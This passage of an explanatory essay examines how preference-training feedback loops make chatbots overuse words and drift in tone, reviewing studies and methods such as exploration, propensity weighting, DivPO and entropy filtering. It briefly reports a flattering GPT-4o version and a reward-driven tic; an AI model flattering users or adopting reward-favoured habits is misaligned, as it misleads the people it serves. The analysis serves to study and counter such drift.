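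A larger follow-up, Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), came closer to a positive result. Juzek and Ward had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue almost 10,000 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them more often than human writers did. The researchers then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between abstracts with many of these words and abstracts with few. Participants chose the abstracts with many in 52.4% of the 4,039 usable comparisons.

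Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent. Their second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs of abstracts. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 52.4% could easily be chance. "Nuanced", the word with the biggest increase, also doesn't fit the explanation well. Abstracts with many of the words won only 46.6% of their pairs when they included "nuanced".

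Even a real preference of this size would not produce the increase in a single mild round of training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning 52.4% of comparisons corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would favour the preferred kind of abstract by 2.6 to 1, whereas "nuanced" became about 84 times as frequent. A weaker penalty or many rounds could produce a larger effect, but the study tested neither.

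The tuned Llama version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so preference training is not the only difference between the two versions. Juzek and Ward argue that fine-tuning is not known to cause overuse of words, but the goblin case suggests that it could if the examples come from a model that already has the habit. Juzek and Ward's studies make a good case that much of the overuse arises after the initial training on large amounts of text, but they can't show which later stage is responsible.

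Claims about patterns longer than a single word have even less support. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which examines models' frequent use of emphatic self-correction, calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source. It argues that if preference training can make single words more common, it can do the same for a whole construction. But it relies on the first "delve" study, which did not establish what role RLHF played.

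### Why a word is easier to catch than a tone

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs. Researchers can check whether a single word is a tic by comparing how often it appears in a model's responses and in similar human writing. OpenAI's investigation also depended on counting words. Its staff could search ChatGPT's responses for "goblin", compare the rewards of responses with and without it, and filter it out of the training data. Even so, the habit persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and the first count included goblins only because one researcher had noticed them.

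A text search can't find excessive confidence. A model can state a guess as flatly as a fact without using any telltale word, and the sentence is overconfident only if the evidence is weak, so a reader has to know the subject to spot it. The same review gives the example of canned empathy, where a reader has to judge whether a reassuring reply addresses what the person wrote. Misplaced emphasis is even harder to detect, because every sentence in an answer may be true and relevant while the most important warning comes last.

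A company can have people or a model score these qualities, but the scores are comparable only if the raters apply the same standard to every version. Suppose average confidence, rated from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1, rises by 0.05 with each new version. A large company could easily collect the roughly 6,400 answers per version that would usually be enough to detect one such step. But if the raters get used to the new tone and their standard shifts by the same 0.05 each time, the scores stay level. After ten versions the model would be half a point more confident, and no comparison between consecutive versions would have shown the change.

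Overconfidence is also harder to filter out. Developers can delete the few examples that mention a goblin and keep the rest, but if every example expresses slightly too much confidence, they have to rewrite the data or find new examples.

People also tend to turn against a word once they notice it, as Juzek and Ward suspect their raters did with "delve". This reaction can correct the loop if it reaches the preference data. A warmer or more confident tone may never provoke such a reaction, and trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. In its account, OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward but did not explain where the overfamiliarity came from.

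## Measuring a loop and interrupting it

A chatbot's answers can change because earlier ratings influenced its training, because developers added new data, or because users began asking for different things. To tell whether a feedback loop caused a change, a developer needs comparisons that vary one cause at a time.

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any. Nobody can observe the second prediction, so they add a little random noise to each published prediction and check whether the next ones move with it. The noise is unrelated to anything else, so it can only affect later predictions through feedback. If each unit of noise raises the next prediction by β, then n predictions give an estimate of β with a standard error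 of about

σ / (σ_ν × √n)

where σ is the natural spread of the next predictions and σ_ν is the spread of the noise. With σ = 0.5, σ_ν = 0.25 and 100,000 predictions, the standard error is 0.006, small enough to detect feedback of a few per cent. In a pilot on a search engine's classifier, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback. But the team had added simulated feedback to historical logs, so this was not a live test.

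A chatbot developer could do something similar with phrases. It would pick a few hundred harmless phrases, make a random half slightly more common in deployed answers, and check whether the next version used that half more often. This would measure feedback on phrases but not on tone.

### Comparing successive versions

Running the same prompts on every version of a model separates changes in the model from changes in what people ask. For example, mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and a fixed set of prompts would have shown whether the model itself had changed. The settings must also stay constant. In *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026), every model in a six-generation experiment wrote about the same 40 topics at the same temperature. Fixed prompts can't identify the cause of a change, because new versions usually differ in several ways. The prompts also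 miss habits that appear only in long conversations or on subjects the prompts don't cover.

Variety has to be measured both within and across prompts. A model that gives one fixed answer to each question has varied answers across prompts, but a user who asks the same question twice gets the same text. Another model may word every answer differently and still open them all with a compliment, which a within-prompt measure could easily miss. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two models for five words that could appear in a story called "The Eyes of the World". Over 16 answers, the one trained with ordinary DPO used "witness" 11 times and only 31 different words. The one trained for variety used 58 different words and had the same average reward score, so a developer who tracked only the score would have missed the difference. Neither the within-prompt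 nor the across-prompt measure shows whether a feedback loop or some other part of training reduced the variety.

A word-frequency audit looks for words that have become more common. If it tests 50,000 words at the usual 5% significance level, about 2,500 will look suspicious by chance, so it needs a much stricter threshold. It should also compare each version with a much older one. If a new version is released every five hours and a word becomes 1% more common each time, the word will be about four times as common after 30 days, though no two consecutive versions differ noticeably. The audit can't detect overconfidence or misplaced emphasis.

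A company could test whether users' tastes have followed the model by showing the same pairs of answers to regular users and to people who have never used the product, then repeating the test later with a new group of non-users. If only the regular users move towards the model's style, exposure may have changed their taste, or people who disliked the style may have left. Giving a random half of the non-users access for a month would separate these explanations. But the comparison can't reveal a weakness that both groups share. Non-users may have read other chatbots' prose, and they may like flattery as much as regular users do.

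### Training a branch without the latest feedback

A more direct test is to train a second version without the latest feedback and keep everything else the same. Any difference between the two versions then comes from the feedback or from chance in training. Repeating one of the runs with a different random seed shows how large the chance differences are.

New ratings would change the model even if they concerned answers written by people, so a change after feedback isn't enough to show a loop. To isolate the model's influence on its own data, developers could train a third branch on an equal number of new ratings of a fixed, older model's answers. If a habit grows with ratings of the latest model's answers but not with ratings of the older model's, a feedback loop is the likely cause. This test can't detect the effects of earlier rounds, which all the branches inherit, and one round is too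 short to reveal slow compounding.

Each branch needs its own users for many rounds, and data from different branches can mix. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a test on a large recommender in which some countries got an algorithm that promoted recent content. Among the other countries, those whose content overlapped more with that of the treated countries engaged more with the promoted material. Data from the treated countries had apparently influenced recommendations elsewhere. In a chatbot test, such mixing could make a loop look weaker than it is.

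Each branch can instead learn only from its own users, but then it has less data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) warns that this is especially harmful when few users get the new version. If one branch has 5% of users and the other has 95%, the difference between them may only reflect how much data each had. Brennan and colleagues describe how earlier researchers dealt with this, which was to compare two branches of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis.

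*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this kind on a short-video platform with billions of users. One group's recommender deliberately showed videos whose appeal was uncertain, while the other's did not. The researchers trained a model on each group's data alone and then served both models through the same non-exploring system, so that only the training data differed. The model trained on the exploratory data satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing for three months, so a test lasting a few weeks would have underestimated it. But both groups' systems learned from their own choices, so the experiment compares two loops and doesn't measure what would happen without one.

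### What exploration costs

Deliberate exploration can correct the error in the earlier example, where users like style A 60% of the time and style B 70%, but B loses its place after three unlucky ratings. Suppose the developers show B in 5% of the next 10,000 responses and users rate them all. B gets 500 ratings, and its measured approval rate has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2 percentage points

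The true gap of 10 points is almost five standard errors, so the chance that B still looks no better than A is about one in a million.

If B had been worse, with an approval rate of 50%, the experiment would have lost 50 approvals and lowered the overall rate from 60% to 59.5%. Wrongly discarding B when it is better loses 1,000 approvals in every 10,000 responses. Even if the developers think B has only a 5% chance of being 10 points better and is otherwise 10 points worse, they can expect exploration to gain more approvals than it loses, on average, by the end of the following 10,000 responses.

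Testing is usually harder than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, most users don't rate answers. If only one response in 100 gets a rating, collecting 500 ratings of B takes a million responses, and the developer loses 5,000 approvals if B is worse. Second, developers rarely have just one alternative to test. If 100 alternative styles share the 500 ratings, each gets five, and the standard error is about 20 points. Lost approvals are also a poor measure of harm where a bad answer can do real damage, as in medical advice, and there it makes more sense to show the alternatives to paid raters first.

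Exploration has worked in deployed recommenders. Su and colleagues reserved places for new and little-watched videos, and stopped promoting each one once it had attracted a set number of positive reactions. The number of videos that then earned more than 100 further positive reactions within a week rose by 119%. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of several thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million reactions, so exploration had found popular videos as well as obscure ones. *Online Matching* (2023) measured a loss of only 0.05% in overall engagement while such a system explored new videos. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), a similar system slightly reduced the time users spent on the platform but encouraged creators to upload more.

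A chatbot would have to explore traits, such as bluntness, instead of items. Developers would also need outside examples of any trait the policy no longer produces. Exploration also doesn't stop tastes from changing. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a larger pool of items slowed degeneration in systems that explored, but sped it up in those that always served the highest-scoring items.

### Weighting ratings by how likely they were

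Even with exploration, ratings of A outnumber ratings of B by 19 to 1, so a reward model trained on them has more reason to be accurate about A. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by giving more weight to ratings that were less likely to appear in the data. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, write the average error of a model's predictions as

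R = (1/N) × Σ δ_i / P_i

The sum runs over the observed ratings, δ_i is the error on rating i, P_i is its propensity (the probability of observing it), and N is the number of possible ratings, observed or not. A rating with a propensity of 5% appears one time in 20 and counts 20 times, so on average the sum equals the total error over all N ratings.

The same formula works for approvals in place of errors. In the example, the plain average over 10,000 ratings is 60.5%, because nearly all of them are ratings of A. Dividing the 5,700 approvals of A by 0.95 and the 350 approvals of B by 0.05 gives 6,000 and 7,000. Their sum, 13,000, is 65% of the 20,000 possible ratings (one per style on each occasion), which is the true average for the two styles.

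Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings whose gaps they had filled in artificially, so they knew every true rating. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. Another gave five stars to some four-star films, and its true average error was 0.026 stars. Simulated users mostly rated films they liked, which hid the mistakes about bad films. Without weighting, the estimated errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. With weighting, the estimates matched the true errors almost exactly.

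Weighted training also improved predictions on real data. It cut the squared error on Yahoo song ratings from 1.89 to 0.99, measured on songs chosen at random. The error on ratings of coats in a simulated shop fell less, from 1.20 to 1.09. Both tests used existing datasets rather than a live product. Recommender researchers still use the method widely, according to *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026).

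Weighting can't replace exploration, because if the system never shows B, B's propensity is zero and there is no rating to weight. Even the Yahoo result relied on a small sample of ratings of random songs to estimate the propensities. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017), Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler describe this problem in commercial translation systems, which record only the most probable translation. They found ways to learn from such records, but tested them only in simulation. The eBay users whose feedback trained the system in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) also saw only one translation of each text.

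For whole texts, the weights quickly become unusable. A model writes an answer token by token, so the answer's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole answer had a probability of about 6 × 10^(−61), and no sensible calculation can count a rating 10^60 times. Developers therefore use a ratio, which corrects for the difference between the old policy that wrote the answer and the new one in training:

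W(y) = Π_t [ π_new(y_t) / π_old(y_t) ]

Here π(y_t) is the probability a policy gives to token t after the preceding text. Even if the ratio for each token is close to 1, the product of the ratios can be very large or very small. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple rule in which the variance of the logarithm of the weight grows in proportion to length, reaching tσ² after t tokens. If the logarithms are independent and follow a bell curve, n weighted ratings carry about as much information as n × exp(−tσ²) unweighted ones. The table assumes σ = 0.1, so each token's probability typically differs by about 10% between the two policies.

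| Length of answer | What 10,000 ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 3,700 |
| 400 tokens | 180 |
| 1,000 tokens | less than one |

One workaround uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which stays close to 1 at any length. But *VESPO* (2026) points out that this adds a bias that depends on length. If the true weight of a 400-token answer is 55, the geometric mean is only 1.01, so almost none of the correction remains. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) instead weights groups of similar sentences, which avoids huge weights and adds only a small bias. Weighting by style, as in the example with A and B, follows the same idea, but it works only if the developers know which styles matter.

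### Keeping variety in the training data

Developers can also choose training examples that preserve variety. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, changes which answers form a preference pair. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. In the team's story experiments, ordinary DPO pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO instead prefers the most unusual of the answers close to the top score and rejects the most typical of those close to the bottom score. A setting, ρ, defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. An answer counts as unusual if, for example, it uses rare words or the model gives it a low probability.

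The team tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. In one task, the model invented 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The table shows the number of different names, cities and jobs as a share of all valid answers, averaged over the three.

| Method | Pairs built once from the original model | Pairs rebuilt from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
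| DivPO, favouring rare words | 45.0% | 54.1% |

The top row shows a feedback loop reducing the variety of a model's answers. Variety fell much further when the model kept learning from its own latest answers, even though every correctly formatted description of a person earned the same reward. With DivPO, the same loop increased variety. The widely quoted gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between the two figures in the right-hand column, and the higher figure is more than six times the lower.

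The gains were smaller on less artificial tasks. For lists of story keywords, DivPO with ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more variety than DPO and a 6.4% lower reward score. When the original model turned the keywords into full stories, the stories contained only 15% more distinct words. The models trained with DivPO did not write these stories, so the test is weak evidence about the variety of their own prose.

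Variety doesn't help if the varied answers are bad. *DIVE* (2025) found that choosing pairs only for variety could lower accuracy, probably because it picked poor outliers. Its method therefore removes extreme outliers first. DivPO relies on the reward model to exclude bad answers, so it can't correct that model's errors. If the reward model wrongly gives style B a low score, B never becomes a preferred example, however rare it is.

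Mitchell's filter needs no reward model or language model. It estimates a text's entropy rate, the average amount of new information per word, from repetitions within the text:

H = n × log₂(n) / Σ Λ_i

Here n is the number of words, and Λ_i is the length of the shortest sequence starting at word i that has not appeared earlier in the text. Repetitive text has large values of Λ_i and therefore a low H. Scoring a 1,500-word document takes less than 10 milliseconds.

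In each of the experiment's six generations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 documents, and the next model trained on 40 of them. Mitchell chose the 40 at random, by the model's own uncertainty about each word, or by entropy rate. The final entropy rate was 0.79 bits per word with random choice, 1.16 with choice by uncertainty, and 1.43 with choice by entropy rate. Compared with random choice, choosing by entropy rate left 42% more distinct three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition. Choosing by uncertainty brought no significant gain on these three measures.

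The filter slowed the collapse but did not stop it. The documents it selected in the first round had averaged 3.98 bits per word. The filter also did not protect general ability, since scores on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 73% to about 65% under all three methods. Each method had only one chain of models at this size, so the significance tests, which compare documents, can't rule out chance differences between chains. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, which makes chance less likely.

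For a chatbot, a bigger limitation is that the filter checks one document at a time. A thousand stories with the same plot could all pass, as could a thousand answers that each mention a goblin once. The experiment also used no preference data, so it doesn't show whether the filter would counteract raters who favour the same style in every round.

### Comparing the costs

Human-written data are expensive because writing takes much longer than rating. If an example takes 20 minutes to write and a comparison takes two, then 10,000 new examples require about 3,300 hours, while 500 extra comparisons require about 17. Unlike extra comparisons, human-written data can counter a preference that raters share, but they also limit changes to the model that users want.

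Pooling feedback across audiences reduces personalisation, so someone who likes blunt answers gets a style that partly reflects everyone else's taste. Slower updates give developers time to run audits, and a company that moves from five-hourly to weekly releases goes through one round a week instead of about 34. But if each round has the same effect as before, the loop still reaches the same result later. Corrections also arrive later, and the reward model becomes outdated, as happened with Meta's social chatbots.

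The table lists the main cost of each measure and the most realistic setting in which developers or researchers have tried it.

| Measure | Main cost | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency audits | Staff time | Deployed chatbots at OpenAI and Meta |
| Raters new to the product | Constant recruitment | Laboratory studies of exposure to AI |
| Separate training branches | Extra training runs, less data for each | Deployed video recommender |
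| Exploration | Some worse answers | Deployed video recommenders |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Noisier estimates | Existing datasets of ratings |
| DivPO | Slightly lower reward scores | Small language model with automatic scoring |
| Entropy-rate filtering | Discarded text | Small language models without preference data |
| Reference data | Writing time | Meta's social chatbots, without a separate test of the effect |
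| Pooling old preference data and restarting the policy | More computation | Anthropic's early assistant, with the separate effects tested only in simulation |
| Pooling feedback across audiences | Less personalisation | Small language models with simulated users |
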